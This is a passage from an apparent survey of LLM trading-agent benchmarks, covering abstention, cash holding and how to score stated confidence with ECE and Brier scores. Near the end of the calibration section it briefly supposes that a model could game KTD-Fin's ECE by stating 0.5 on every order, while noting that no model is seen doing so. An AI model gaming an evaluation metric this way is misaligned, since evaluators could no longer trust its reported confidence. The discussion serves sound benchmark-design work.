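FinAbstain has no empirical results so far. The paper gives a selective accuracy of 68.8% at 72% coverage, compared with 60.6% for a calibrated version that always answers, but Torres and colleagues made these numbers up to show how they would report a real test, and they clearly label them as simulated. Ren and colleagues nevertheless write in their survey that abstaining raised the system's accuracy, so readers who rely on the survey will think the improvement was measured in a real test.

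Selective prediction also fits trading less well than question answering, because an agent that declines to trade keeps whatever it already holds. If it owns a stock and has lost all confidence in its forecast, submitting no order leaves the money at risk. To act on its doubt, it would have to sell, which KTD-Fin records as an order rather than an abstention.

### What hiding the names does to abstention

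Zhu and colleagues tested how their main test model, Step-3.5-Flash, behaves when it has very little information. In one condition it received only a list of stock identifiers and its account state, without prices. In another it received a fixed table of market data, and in a third it could use the six research tools. The results table gives median returns over the short test windows.

| Information | Real names and dates | Blinded |
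|---|---|---|
| Identifiers only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| Fixed table of data | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Research tools | −2.11% | −1.83% |

When the model had no data, it kept everything in cash if the companies had aliases, but if they had their real names, it traded on what it remembered about them and lost a little. The all-cash result is good evidence that the model can recognize a complete lack of information. However, the test was easy because the prompt for this condition said that a model with no basis for a decision could return an empty list.

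Zhu and colleagues overstate the result in their introduction. The model declined to trade in all 25 cases when it saw aliases and no market numbers, but the introduction says it received "the same numbers". In both conditions with data, the blinded model traded and lost money, so it would have done better by not trading.

KTD-Fin's only published abstention rates come from the ten 43-day windows, in which three other models traded with the full set of tools.

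| Model | Names and dates | Abstention rate | Annual turnover | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Visible | 0.18 | 26.7 | −0.15% |
| | Hidden | 0.12 | 29.9 | −1.43% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | Visible | 0.03 | 31.3 | −2.97% |
| | Hidden | 0.00 | 33.7 | −4.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Visible | 0.20 | 21.4 | −0.40% |
| | Hidden | 0.02 | 73.5 | −1.44% |

When Claude could see the names, it placed no order on about nine of the 43 days. When the names were hidden, that fell to about one day, and its turnover more than tripled. The extra active days explain little of that increase. If Claude had traded as much per active day as it did with the names visible, its turnover would have risen only from 21 to about 26 (own calculation), so it must also have traded much more on each active day.

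All three models abstained less when the names were hidden. Hiding the names takes information away, so the models should have abstained more if abstention reflected a judgement about the evidence. For Doubao the change was about one day per window, and three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results do not support the idea that these models abstain more when they have less information.

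A more likely explanation is that masking changes the strategy. With real names, Step-3.5-Flash justified purchases by describing companies as steady or defensive, which is a reason to buy a stock and keep it. With aliases, it compared recent returns, and one of its reasons for selling was that a stock had dropped out of the top 15. Such rankings change every day, so there is always a reason to trade. If Claude behaved similarly, its abstentions with visible names were mostly decisions to keep a full portfolio unchanged. Zhu and colleagues don't publish the reasons or cash ratios for these Claude runs that are needed to check this.

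Wang's results fit this explanation. When agents in rta-bench-1 saw real names, their market exposure was on average 0.21 higher than in the matching blinded run, and it was higher in 38 of 43 pairs. An agent may therefore be taking more risk when it sees real names, even if it abstains more often.

It's also unclear how much the extra trading cost Claude. At KTD-Fin's fees, the additional turnover takes about 0.9 percentage points off the return of a 43-day window, and Claude's median return fell by 1.0 points. But the other two models' returns fell by 1.1 and 1.3 points with almost no additional turnover (own calculations). Something other than fees, perhaps the loss of remembered information, lowered their returns and may have lowered Claude's too.

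An account held entirely in cash would have had a higher median return than any of the six rows in the table. That doesn't make cash the right choice, because an agent that always stayed in cash would have missed the index's average gain of 2.8% per window (own calculation). The index's median return was about zero because it was nearly flat or falling in eight of the ten windows, but it gained 24.3% and 12.1% in the other two.

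### Testing the judgement itself

To test whether an agent abstains when it should, an evaluator needs cases in which acting is right and cases in which it is wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides 263 pairs of such tasks for general-purpose agents that use tools, for example to book travel or manage files. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence, that makes acting wrong in one of them. An agent scores only if it acts in the task where acting is right and declines in the other. An agent that always acts or always declines scores 0%, and one that chooses at random can't average more than 25%.

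Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Liu and colleagues also found that the ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to solve the tasks. Some agents recognized a problem only after taking an irreversible step. One cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The trading equivalent would be selling a holding before discovering that the intended replacement is at its price limit and can't be bought.

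The best model in AgentAbstain also traded the most in KTD-Fin. These results are compatible because the two tests require different skills. AgentAbstain tests whether a model notices a specific flaw in a task. A weak forecast has no visible flaw, so a trading agent has to judge that a plausible reason to buy is not strong enough to cover the cost of the trade.

A paired test could give a trading agent the same step twice, once with an artificial signal that predicts returns and once with the signal replaced by noise. The evaluator would let the agent learn the signal's record from past data, then compare how often it trades in each version. KTD-Fin's condition with aliases and no data tests only the case in which the agent should decline to trade, so a harness that never traded would pass it.

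### Cash in a crash

Cash is easier to study than abstention because researchers can read it from the account without knowing the agent's reasons. In rta-bench-1, agents held on average 57% of their equity in stocks in the 2026 rally, 44% in the falling market of 2022 and 49% in 2020. Single runs ranged from 2% to 98%. Three models in a separate study by Wang were similarly cautious, although their accounts allowed positions of up to twice their equity. None of them borrowed, and their positions averaged 47% of equity.

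The 2020 period shows what an average can hide:

| Date | Market | Average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Peak before the crash | 69% |
| 23 March | Low, 34% below the peak | 14% |
| End of June | After most of the rebound | 42% |

Selling reduced the agents' losses as the market fell. In Wang's news experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 16.6% between the peak and the low, about half of the market's loss. Headlines don't seem to have helped them exit the market, since the same models lost 15.9% without news.

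Holding cash hurt the agents' returns after the fall, when the market recovered. After a fall of 34%, the market has to rise by 51% to return to its peak. An account with 14% in stocks gains only about 7% from that rise if it doesn't buy back (own calculation). The agents bought back late. Over the whole 2020 period, GPT-5.6 Luna returned 0.9% in its blinded runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.7%, compared with 17.2% for SPY.

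The cash ratio can't reveal this kind of mistake, because it ignores timing. Suppose a market falls 30% and then recovers completely. All three of these invented accounts have a cash ratio of 50%:

| Share in stocks during the fall | Share during the recovery | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +3% |
| 100% | 0% | −30% |
| 0% | 100% | +43% |

A chart of the cash share alongside the market level would show the difference, and so would the average cash share before and after large market moves. Either would be easy to publish because the harness already records the cash share and the market level.

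### Cash styles in live trading

Other agents have also adjusted their cash after the market moved. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days from August to October 2025, each choosing among 15 large US stocks and cash. The models are now more than a year old and the test had no trading costs, so its description of behaviour is more useful than its ranking.

LiveTradeBench has no real equivalent of abstention. At every step the model has to state what percentage of the account should be in each stock and in cash, so its cash share is always visible. Even if the model repeats the previous percentages, the system has to trade to restore them because prices have moved.

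Llama4-Scout kept more than 20% in cash throughout, while GPT-5 stayed below 10% except when risk seemed extremely high. Even so, Llama4-Scout's 4.7% return and 2.6% maximum drawdown were close to GPT-5's 5.3% and 2.5%. Llama4-Scout's extra cash didn't produce a smaller drawdown, presumably because the two models also held different stocks.

During a rally in technology stocks in late August, the average cash share of the 21 models fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. After a sharp drop on 10 October, most models raised their cash share again. Yu and colleagues treat these shifts as sensible risk management. But an agent that buys after a rise and sells after a fall profits only if the move continues, and after the 2020 crash prices rebounded instead.

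Gemini-2.5-Pro was an exception on 10 October. It had moved more money into cash before the drop and lost the least of all the models that day. But over the full 50 days, its return of 1.95% was the second-lowest of the 21 models, and its drawdown was the fifth-largest. One well-timed move into cash is weak evidence that an agent can time the market.

According to Ren and colleagues, the longer FINSABER backtests found that earlier LLM strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The agents in rta-bench-1 were also too cautious in rising markets, but not clearly too aggressive in falling ones, since they held the least stock in 2022.

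### Setting the cash share in the prompt

If agents time the market badly, their owners can set the cash share themselves. Wang tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna on nine stocks and index funds, with two runs per period for each rule. The table shows the average change from the normal prompt, in percentage points. The four risk rules combine the conditional cash rule in the first row with three others: hold at most 25% in one stock, sell a stock once it falls 8% below its purchase price, and favour stocks trading above their 200-day average price.

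| Rule in the prompt | Share in stocks | Maximum drawdown | Return, all periods | Return, 2022 | Return, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 | Not given | Not given |
| Always 30% cash | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 | +11.9 | −21.4 |
| Always 50% cash | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 | +24.3 | −24.8 |
| Four risk rules together | −28.1 | −8.0 | −7.5 | +12.6 | −25.5 |

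The conditional cash rule lowered the share held in stocks by about as much as the four rules together. It also reduced drawdown and volatility, and the intervals for both exclude zero. Holding cash helped returns when the market fell in 2022 and hurt them when it recovered in 2020. None of the changes in return over all periods was statistically significant.

The returns are unreliable. In an earlier pilot, the same four risk rules raised the return by an average of 7.3 points across three models, but in the later study they lowered it by 7.5. Wang split the pilot's gain in daily returns, 9.0 points in total, into its sources. Holding less stock on average contributed 4.6 points, the timing of moves in and out of stocks 3.7, and the choice of stocks 1.0. The small remainder came from trades at the open. This breakdown is more informative than a cash ratio because it separates how much cash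 an agent held from when it held it.

Wang concludes that the agents carry out rules reliably, but GPT-5.6 Luna seems to have done more than its instructions required. A rule to keep 30% in cash requires cutting the share in stocks by at most 30 points, and by that much only if the account would otherwise be fully invested. The permanent 30% rule lowered the share by 36.7 points. The conditional rule applied only in uncertain or falling markets, yet it lowered the average over all days by 30.3 points (own inference). The model may have treated a minimum for cash as a general request for caution. An owner who wants 30% in cash and no more should also give the agent an upper limit, and have the account software enforce both limits.

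## How expected calibration error and the Brier score are computed from order confidence

An agent can tell good trades from poor ones in advance only if its confidence is informative. Errors in that confidence can be costly because, as Ren and colleagues point out, agents often size their positions by their stated confidence. KTD-Fin's harness, however, uses the confidence only for scoring.

The expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score both compare stated confidence with results, so both need a rule for deciding whether an order was right. For the Brier score, Zhu and colleagues treat the confidence as the probability that the order's return over the next period is positive. They don't define the "bin accuracy" in their ECE, but they probably use the same rule.

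Suppose an agent places 100 buy orders. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.8, and 33 of those turn out right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 18 of those turn out right.

### Expected calibration error

An evaluator calculates the ECE in four steps:

1. Sort the orders into bins by confidence. KTD-Fin uses ten bins of equal width, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1.
2. Calculate the average confidence and the hit rate in each bin.
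3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of all orders.

ECE = sum over bins of (orders in bin / all orders) × |hit rate − average confidence|

| Confidence | Orders | Right | Hit rate | Gap | Share of orders | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 33 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
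| ECE | | | | | | 0.21 |

The agent's confidence is therefore 21 percentage points away from its hit rate on average. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the gap. An agent that says 0.6 has the same gap of 0.15 whether it is right 75% or 45% of the time. Subtracting the overall hit rate from the average confidence gives the direction. This agent is overconfident, because 0.72 − 0.51 = +0.21.

### The Brier score

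The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the gap between confidence and outcome for every single order, squares it, and averages the results:

Brier score = (1 / number of orders) × sum of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right order and 0 for a wrong one. An order with a confidence of 0.8 adds a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 if it is right and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is wrong.

| Confidence | Outcome | Orders | Squared gap | Total |
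|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Right | 33 | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | Wrong | 27 | 0.64 | 17.28 |
| 0.6 | Right | 18 | 0.16 | 2.88 |
| 0.6 | Wrong | 22 | 0.36 | 7.92 |
| All | | 100 | | 29.40 |

Dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.294. Lower scores are better, and this agent scores worse than it would by assigning 0.5 confidence to every order, which gives 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

Brier scores from other fields are poor benchmarks for trading. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark KalshiBench, calls a score of 0.20 good and roughly equal to that of human forecasters on prediction markets. Many prediction-market questions are easier to forecast than the direction of a stock tomorrow. An agent that is right 55% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.55 is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.2475, barely better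 than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 0.5.

Specialized models don't do much better. Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006), in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, forecast whether 20 stock indices would rise over the next one, two or three months. Their baseline was simply the share of past periods in which the index had risen, which gave probabilities slightly above 0.5. Over the full test, models that also used volatility forecasts improved little on this baseline and often did worse. (Their Brier score is twice the usual one and runs from 0 to 2, so always saying 0.5 scores 0.5.)

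### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of three parts, which separate calibration from information. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the formulas:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

| Part | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Weighted average of (confidence − hit rate)² | 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.0465 |
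| Resolution | Weighted average of (hit rate of the group − overall hit rate)² | 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.06² = 0.0024 |
| Uncertainty | Overall hit rate × (1 − overall hit rate) | 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499 |

The parts give 0.0465 − 0.0024 + 0.2499, which is 0.2940 again.

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much the hit rate varies across confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the overall hit rate, and it equals the Brier score of an agent that always states that rate as its confidence.

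A forecast is useful, in Siegert's sense, if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. This agent's resolution is about a twentieth of its reliability term, so it would have scored better by stating the overall hit rate, 0.51, as its confidence on every order. KalshiBench expresses the same comparison as a Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the agent's Brier score divided by the Brier score of that constant forecast. Here it is 1 − 0.294/0.2499, or −0.18. A positive value would mean that the agent's confidence is a better forecast than the overall hit rate.

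Resolution also limits what an agent can gain by skipping its least trusted trades. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, derive this limit for an agent that keeps only the share *k* of orders with the highest confidence:

largest possible gain in hit rate = √(resolution × (1 − *k*) / *k*)

Keeping only the 60 orders with 0.8 confidence gives √(0.0024 × 0.4/0.6) = 0.04, which is exactly the rise in hit rate from 51% for all orders to 55% for those 60.

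### What each score misses

The three agents below are each right on half of their orders.

| Agent | ECE | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.3725 | 0.1225 | 0 |
| Says 0.9 on half its orders (60% right) and 0.8 on the rest (40% right) | 0.35 | 0.365 | 0.125 | 0.01 |

The agent that always reports a confidence of 0.5 has the best score on both measures, although its confidence contains no information. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that any forecaster that always states its average hit rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be correct.

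Only the agent that reports 0.9 or 0.8 gives useful confidence values, because its owner could trade just the orders at 0.9 and be right 60% of the time. Yet it has the same ECE as the agent that always reports 0.85, and nearly the same Brier score.

Miscalibration is also easier to repair than a lack of information. If past records show that orders with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right 60% of the time and those at 0.8 only 40%, the account software can replace the stated confidences with those hit rates. If later orders are right at the same rates, the agent's ECE falls to zero and its Brier score to 0.24, the lowest of the three agents. No similar correction can help the other two agents, because they give every order the same confidence.

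Singh and Rezaeimanesh show that forecasts can have a low ECE and still carry little information about outcomes. They had language models predict from news headlines whether Nasdaq-100 stocks would rise or fall, and derived confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the words "UP" and "DOWN". Rescaling the confidences with a single number fitted on earlier data cut the ECE from about 0.47 to between 0.03 and 0.04, but left the forecasts in the same order. Across every method they tried for extracting confidence, resolution was between 0.07% and 0.4% of uncertainty. The forecasts were right 50.3% to 51.8% of the time, no better than always giving the more common answer.

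The ECE has a further weakness when hit rates hardly vary between agents, as is likely for next-day stock returns. If two agents place identical orders and are right half the time, the one that outputs a confidence of 0.75 on every order has an ECE of 0.25, and the one that outputs 0.85 has an ECE of 0.35. A ranking by ECE may then mostly reflect the confidence value each model tends to output.

Neither score accounts for the size of gains and losses. An agent that is right 60% of the time still loses money if its losses are twice as large as its gains. A rule that turns confidence into position sizes therefore needs more than a calibrated probability. According to Singh and Rezaeimanesh, the ideal size depends on the expected profit relative to its variance.

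### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by stating anything other than its real belief. It is strictly proper if every departure from that belief makes the expected score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. Suppose an agent believes that an order has a probability *p* of being right but states *q*:

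expected score = *p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The agent can't change the term *p* × (1 − *p*), and the term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only if the confidence it states, *q*, equals its belief, *p*. If its belief is 0.55, its expected Brier score is 0.2475 when it states 0.55 and 0.3375 when it states 0.85.

Averaging absolute gaps instead of squared ones removes this property, because it rewards exaggerated confidence. An agent with a belief of 0.55 has an expected score of 0.495 if it states 0.55, but a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.45 if it states 1 (own calculation). Christoffersen and colleagues report the absolute average as well, because a few confident mistakes can dominate the squared version.

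The ECE has the opposite problem and rewards vagueness. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. One forecaster knows each probability and states it, while another always says 0.5. With 100 events and ten equal-width bins, the scores would be about as follows (own calculation):

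| Forecaster | Expected ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| States each true probability | 0.08 | 0.241 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has twice the ECE because its forecasts are spread over four bins, so each bin has fewer events and a noisier hit rate. The Brier score ranks the two forecasters correctly. Without bins, the ECE would be even more misleading, because nearly every honest forecast is a different number and would form its own group, with a hit rate of 0% or 100%. The honest forecaster's ECE would then be at least one third.

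Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that, under the calibration measures known at the time, a forecaster's measured error never rises when it replaces all its forecasts with their average, whatever the outcomes. The agent with the 100 orders could have given every order a confidence of 0.72 and kept its ECE of 0.21, while hiding which orders it was more confident in.

They also construct a calibration measure that does reward honesty. It splits the orders by confidence at a random boundary between 0 and 1, sums confidence minus outcome on each side, adds the squares of the two sums, and divides by the square of the number of orders. The measure is the average of this result over all possible boundaries. For the 100 orders it is 0.0405, compared with an expected value of about 0.002 if the agent's confidence were correct. Evaluators who want to measure calibration alone could report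 it next to the Brier score, which also rewards honesty but depends on more than calibration.

KTD-Fin includes the ECE in its metric panel and prompts the model to maximize the benchmark score. A model could probably bring its ECE close to zero by writing 0.5 as its confidence on every order, without forecasting any better. There is no sign that any model did this, and the published prompt doesn't mention calibration.

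### The event

Every formula so far assumes that the agent and the evaluator mean the same thing by "right". For general agents, Lin and colleagues note that the choice of success label determines what a calibration measure describes. In KTD-Fin this is the biggest difficulty, because the prompt asks only for a `confidence` between 0 and 1 and doesn't say confidence in what. A model that writes 0.85 on a buy order could mean any of these:

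- The stock will rise tomorrow.
- The stock will rise while the account holds it.
- The stock will do better than the index.
- The order suits the portfolio.
- The signal is strong, on a scale from none (0) to perfect (1).

If the stated confidence measures signal strength, 0 would mean a coin toss and 0.7 would correspond to a probability of 0.85. The published order format also includes a sample value of 0.75, which a model may copy or stay close to.

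The printed step by Step-3.5-Flash suggests that the model's confidence wasn't based on the next day alone. It gave a confidence of 0.85 to the stock with the highest 20-day return, which it called a "core allocation", and 0.82 to the stock with the highest one-day and five-day returns.

For sell orders, the evaluator has to reverse the sign of the return, because an agent that sells expecting a fall is right if the stock falls. Zhu and colleagues refer to the order's "realized next-period return" and don't say whether they reverse it for sell orders. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.75 on every order, places equal numbers of buy and sell orders, and is right about the direction 55% of the time for each. With the sign reversed for sell orders, its hit rate is 55% and its ECE is 0.20. Without the reversal, the sell orders are scored as right only 45% of the time, which lowers the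 overall hit rate to 50% and raises the ECE to 0.25.

Models make many sales for reasons other than expecting the price to fall. In one published example, Step-3.5-Flash described a stock as strong but sold part of the holding because its weight, 10.38%, was above a supposed 10% cap. In another, it sold a stock to buy a better one. Its confidence in such an order can be justified even if the stock rises the next day.

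The meaning of "next period" is also unclear. KTD-Fin fills orders at the next day's open, so a return measured from the previous close would include the overnight move, which the account misses on a purchase, while a return measured from the open would exclude it. The stated event is a positive return rather than a return above the index, so on a day when the whole market falls 2%, almost every purchase counts as wrong, including purchases of the stocks that fell least.

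### The horizon

The most important ambiguity is probably the period that the agent has in mind. Christoffersen and Diebold (2002), in *Financial Asset Returns, Market Timing, and Volatility Dynamics*, give the link between a probability and a return. If returns follow a normal distribution, then

probability of a positive return = Φ(average return / volatility)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio in brackets is a Sharpe ratio for the period in question. For a probability of 0.85 it has to be 1.04. If the period is one day, multiplying by √252 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 16. The best of the ten models in KTD-Fin achieved 1.15. A truthful 0.55 for the next day corresponds to an annual ratio of about 2, which would still be excellent.

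The same statement is far less extreme over a longer period, because average returns grow in proportion to time while volatility grows only with the square root of time. The table shows the annual Sharpe ratio a stock would need for a stated confidence to be accurate over different horizons. The last two columns assume that an agent always gives a confidence of 0.85 and is perfectly calibrated over its own horizon, but the evaluator scores it on the next day's return (own calculations).

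| Horizon the agent means | Sharpe ratio for 0.55 | Sharpe ratio for 0.85 | Next-day hit rate | ECE on next-day returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.0 | 16.5 | 85% | 0 |
| 5 days | 0.9 | 7.4 | 68% | 0.17 |
| 20 days | 0.4 | 3.7 | 59% | 0.26 |
| 36 days | 0.3 | 2.7 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 1 year | 0.1 | 1.0 | 53% | 0.32 |

An agent that was perfectly calibrated over a year would therefore have an ECE of about 0.32, well within the range that Zhu and colleagues report for their ten models. A high ECE may reflect a mismatch between two questions as much as overconfidence.

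This result doesn't depend on returns being normally distributed. Real daily returns have more small moves and more extreme ones than a normal distribution predicts. Under a Student t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed alternative, a confidence of 0.85 for the next day still requires an annual Sharpe ratio of about 13 (own calculation).

The mismatch of horizons doesn't rule out overconfidence, though. A stock with a volatility of 30% would need an expected return of about 82% a year to justify a confidence of 0.85 over 36 days, the longest average holding period that any of the ten models could have had (own calculation). Nothing in the models' stock-picking record suggests that they can regularly find such stocks. In rta-bench-1, the agents' trades beat the S&P 500 fund only half the time over five days, so a five-day horizon wouldn't have justified high confidence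 there either.

Evaluators can separate the two explanations by scoring the same orders over one, five, 20 and 60 days. If the hit rate against the index rises towards the stated confidence over longer periods, the agent's confidence probably referred to a longer period. If the hit rate stays near 50%, the agent was overconfident. The hit rate has to be measured against the index because, in a rising market, more stocks show a gain over longer periods anyway.

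In *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* (2003), Christoffersen and Diebold argue that the direction of returns is unlikely to be predictable from day to day but is more likely to be predictable over two or three months. They report that the direction of US stock returns is predictable in the way their theory implies.

This predictability comes from volatility and requires no skill at choosing stocks. If two stocks both have an expected return of 10% a year, the chance of a gain over three months is 63% for the one with a volatility of 15% and 54% for the one with a volatility of 45%. Over one day, the chances are 51.7% and 50.6% (own calculations). An agent that only gives less volatile stocks a higher confidence could show some resolution over a quarter, but almost none over a day.

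### Small samples and the choice of bins

Even a perfectly calibrated agent has an ECE above zero, because hit rates vary by chance and absolute gaps can't cancel each other out. For a bin of independent orders with a true hit rate near 50%, the expected gap is

expected gap from chance alone ≈ 0.4 / √(orders in the bin)

This is 0.08 for 25 orders, 0.04 for 100 and 0.02 for 400 (own calculation). An agent that trades rarely will therefore tend to have a higher ECE than an equally well calibrated agent that trades often.

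The bias shrinks when the true gap is large. In the example, the gap of 0.25 at a confidence of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance would rarely reverse its direction. Small bins can't explain an ECE of 0.3, but they make it hard to recognize a well-calibrated agent.

Chance also inflates resolution, since the hit rates of two groups will differ somewhat even if the agent can't tell them apart. Siegert describes a correction that subtracts the amount expected by chance. Applied to the 100 orders, it lowers the reliability term from 0.0465 to 0.0414 and the resolution from 0.0024 to about −0.0001. The difference between hit rates of 55% and 45% is no larger than chance would produce, so these orders provide no evidence that the agent's orders at 0.8 confidence are better than those at 0.6. In Siegert's simulation with 250 forecasts, the correction removed about nine tenths of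 the average error in resolution.

Using fewer, larger bins reduces the bias but can hide real errors. Suppose an agent is more confident in its worse orders: it places 50 orders at 0.81 confidence, of which 90% turn out right, and 50 at 0.89, of which 80% do. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 orders fall between 0.8 and 0.9. The average confidence and the hit rate are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.09.

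Binning also distorts the three parts of the Brier score. For these orders they add up to 0.1275, while the Brier score is 0.1331. The difference comes from variation inside the bin, and Siegert mentions two extra terms that account for it. The Brier score itself doesn't depend on bins, so it is safer for comparing agents.

The right number of bins depends on the sample size. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated forecasters whose true calibration error was known and found that the number of bins with the smallest bias grows with the sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a squared version of the ECE, that the bias becomes negligible only if there are few bins relative to the number of forecasts. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) follows the common convention of ten equal-width bins. Lin and colleagues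 warn that the number of bins, and the choice between equal-width bins and bins with equal numbers of forecasts, can change which method ranks best.

The ten-bin convention suits trading orders badly. Agents have little reason to buy a stock at a confidence of 0.3, so most orders probably fall into a few of the bins. Models also tend to write round numbers, many of which lie exactly on a bin boundary. An order at 0.8 shares a bin with orders at 0.75 if the evaluator puts boundary values in the lower bin, and with orders at 0.85 if the evaluator puts them in the upper one. Zhu and colleagues don't say which they did. If a model uses only a handful of confidence values, evaluators can avoid the problem by grouping orders by exact value and publishing the number of orders and the hit rate for each.

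### Orders that succeed or fail together

The formulas for chance treat orders as independent, but the outcomes of all purchases made on one day depend on the same market. If the returns of any two stocks have a correlation of 0.3, their rise-or-fall outcomes have a correlation of about 0.19. Ten purchases on the same day then contain about as much information as 3.6 independent ones (own calculation).

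Barton and colleagues learned this from their own fleets of cryptocurrency agents. Their first methodological rule is to treat the market day, never the single trade, as the unit of evidence. In their data, intervals calculated from single positions were about 2.5 times too narrow. At that ratio, 1,000 positions provide only as much information as 160 independent ones. The ECE of a perfectly calibrated agent would also be about 2.5 times as high as the formula above gives, or 0.05 rather than 0.02 for bins of 400 orders (own calculations).

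An evaluator can get realistic intervals by resampling whole days instead of single orders. Scoring each stock against the index also helps because it removes most of the shared market movement.

Longer horizons worsen the shortage of independent outcomes. The 548 days of KTD-Fin contain 109 non-overlapping five-day periods but only 27 non-overlapping 20-day periods. An agent that trades daily still produces an outcome for every order, but the periods over which those outcomes are measured overlap. A 20-day horizon may match the period the agent's confidence refers to and still leave too little data to measure its calibration precisely.

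Calibrated confidence in each order also doesn't show an account's owner how likely the orders are to fail together. Suppose an agent correctly gives each of ten purchases a 0.6 probability of success. The chance that all ten fail is about 0.01% if they are independent, but 40% if they always move together. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent works in several steps, perfect calibration at every step doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole task.

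### How a prompt should ask for confidence

The wording of the request can change a model's reported confidence a lot. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small vision models on the same foggy images with three wordings of the request for confidence. Qwen3-VL-2B answered 22% of the questions correctly, and its average confidence was 0.90, 0.73 or 0.96, depending on the wording. The highest average came from the wording that told the model to give a low number if the image was too unclear. The same wording produced the lowest average with another model.

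Larger models are probably less sensitive to how they are asked for their confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared different requests and found that larger models gave more stable answers. Its prompts ask how confident the model is that an answer is correct, which is clear enough for a factual question, but a trade has no correct answer until someone specifies the event and the date. Singh and Rezaeimanesh did this for their headline forecasts by asking first for the direction and then for a whole number from 0 to 100, with 50 defined as completely uncertain.

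A request for a KTD-Fin agent could read as follows:

> For each purchase, state the probability that the stock will return more than the CSI 300 from the open at which the order fills to the open five trading days later. For each sale, state the probability that it will return less. Write 0.5 if you have no view and 1 if you are certain. Your score is the squared difference between this number and the outcome, so you can expect to score best by giving your honest estimate.

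This wording specifies the event, the period and the direction of the forecast for sales. Comparing the stock with the index prevents a rising market from making every purchase look right. An agent that sells only to raise cash can write 0.5, which keeps such orders from counting as failed forecasts. Naming the scoring rule is meant to encourage the model to report its actual confidence, although it's uncertain how much language models respond to such incentives.

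Five days is a compromise between the holding periods of the models that trade most and least often. The harness could also prompt models for probabilities over one day and 20 days. If an edge persists at a constant rate, a probability of 0.55 for one day corresponds to about 0.71 for 20 days (own calculation). A model that gives 0.85 for both periods is probably not accounting for the horizon.

The prompt should keep this probability separate from the target weight, because a sensible agent may put little money into a likely but small gain, or a lot into a less certain but larger one. The probability doesn't include the size of the gain, so also asking for the expected return would let the evaluator check whether a trade was worth its cost.

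Finally, the harness should collect the agent's probabilities for some stocks it doesn't trade, such as 20 chosen at random each day. Because the agent chooses its own trades, scores based only on its orders can't show whether the stocks it passed over would have done just as well. Barton and colleagues regard results as purely descriptive when they are based only on trades taken. When they dropped that restriction in one analysis, their data grew from 916 positions to 104,780 hourly observations of the market.

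## What tests of stated confidence have found

In KTD-Fin, the ten models' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.246 to 0.425, so their stated confidence differed from their hit rate by 25 to 43 percentage points on average. Zhu and colleagues publish no hit rates or average confidences, but a model would have errors of this size if it stated much the same high confidence on every order and was right about half the time. The third column shows the constant confidence that would give each model its ECE at a hit rate of exactly 50% (own calculation).

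| Model | ECE | Constant confidence needed | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.246 | 0.75 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.272 | 0.77 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.303 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.306 | 0.81 | 10 |
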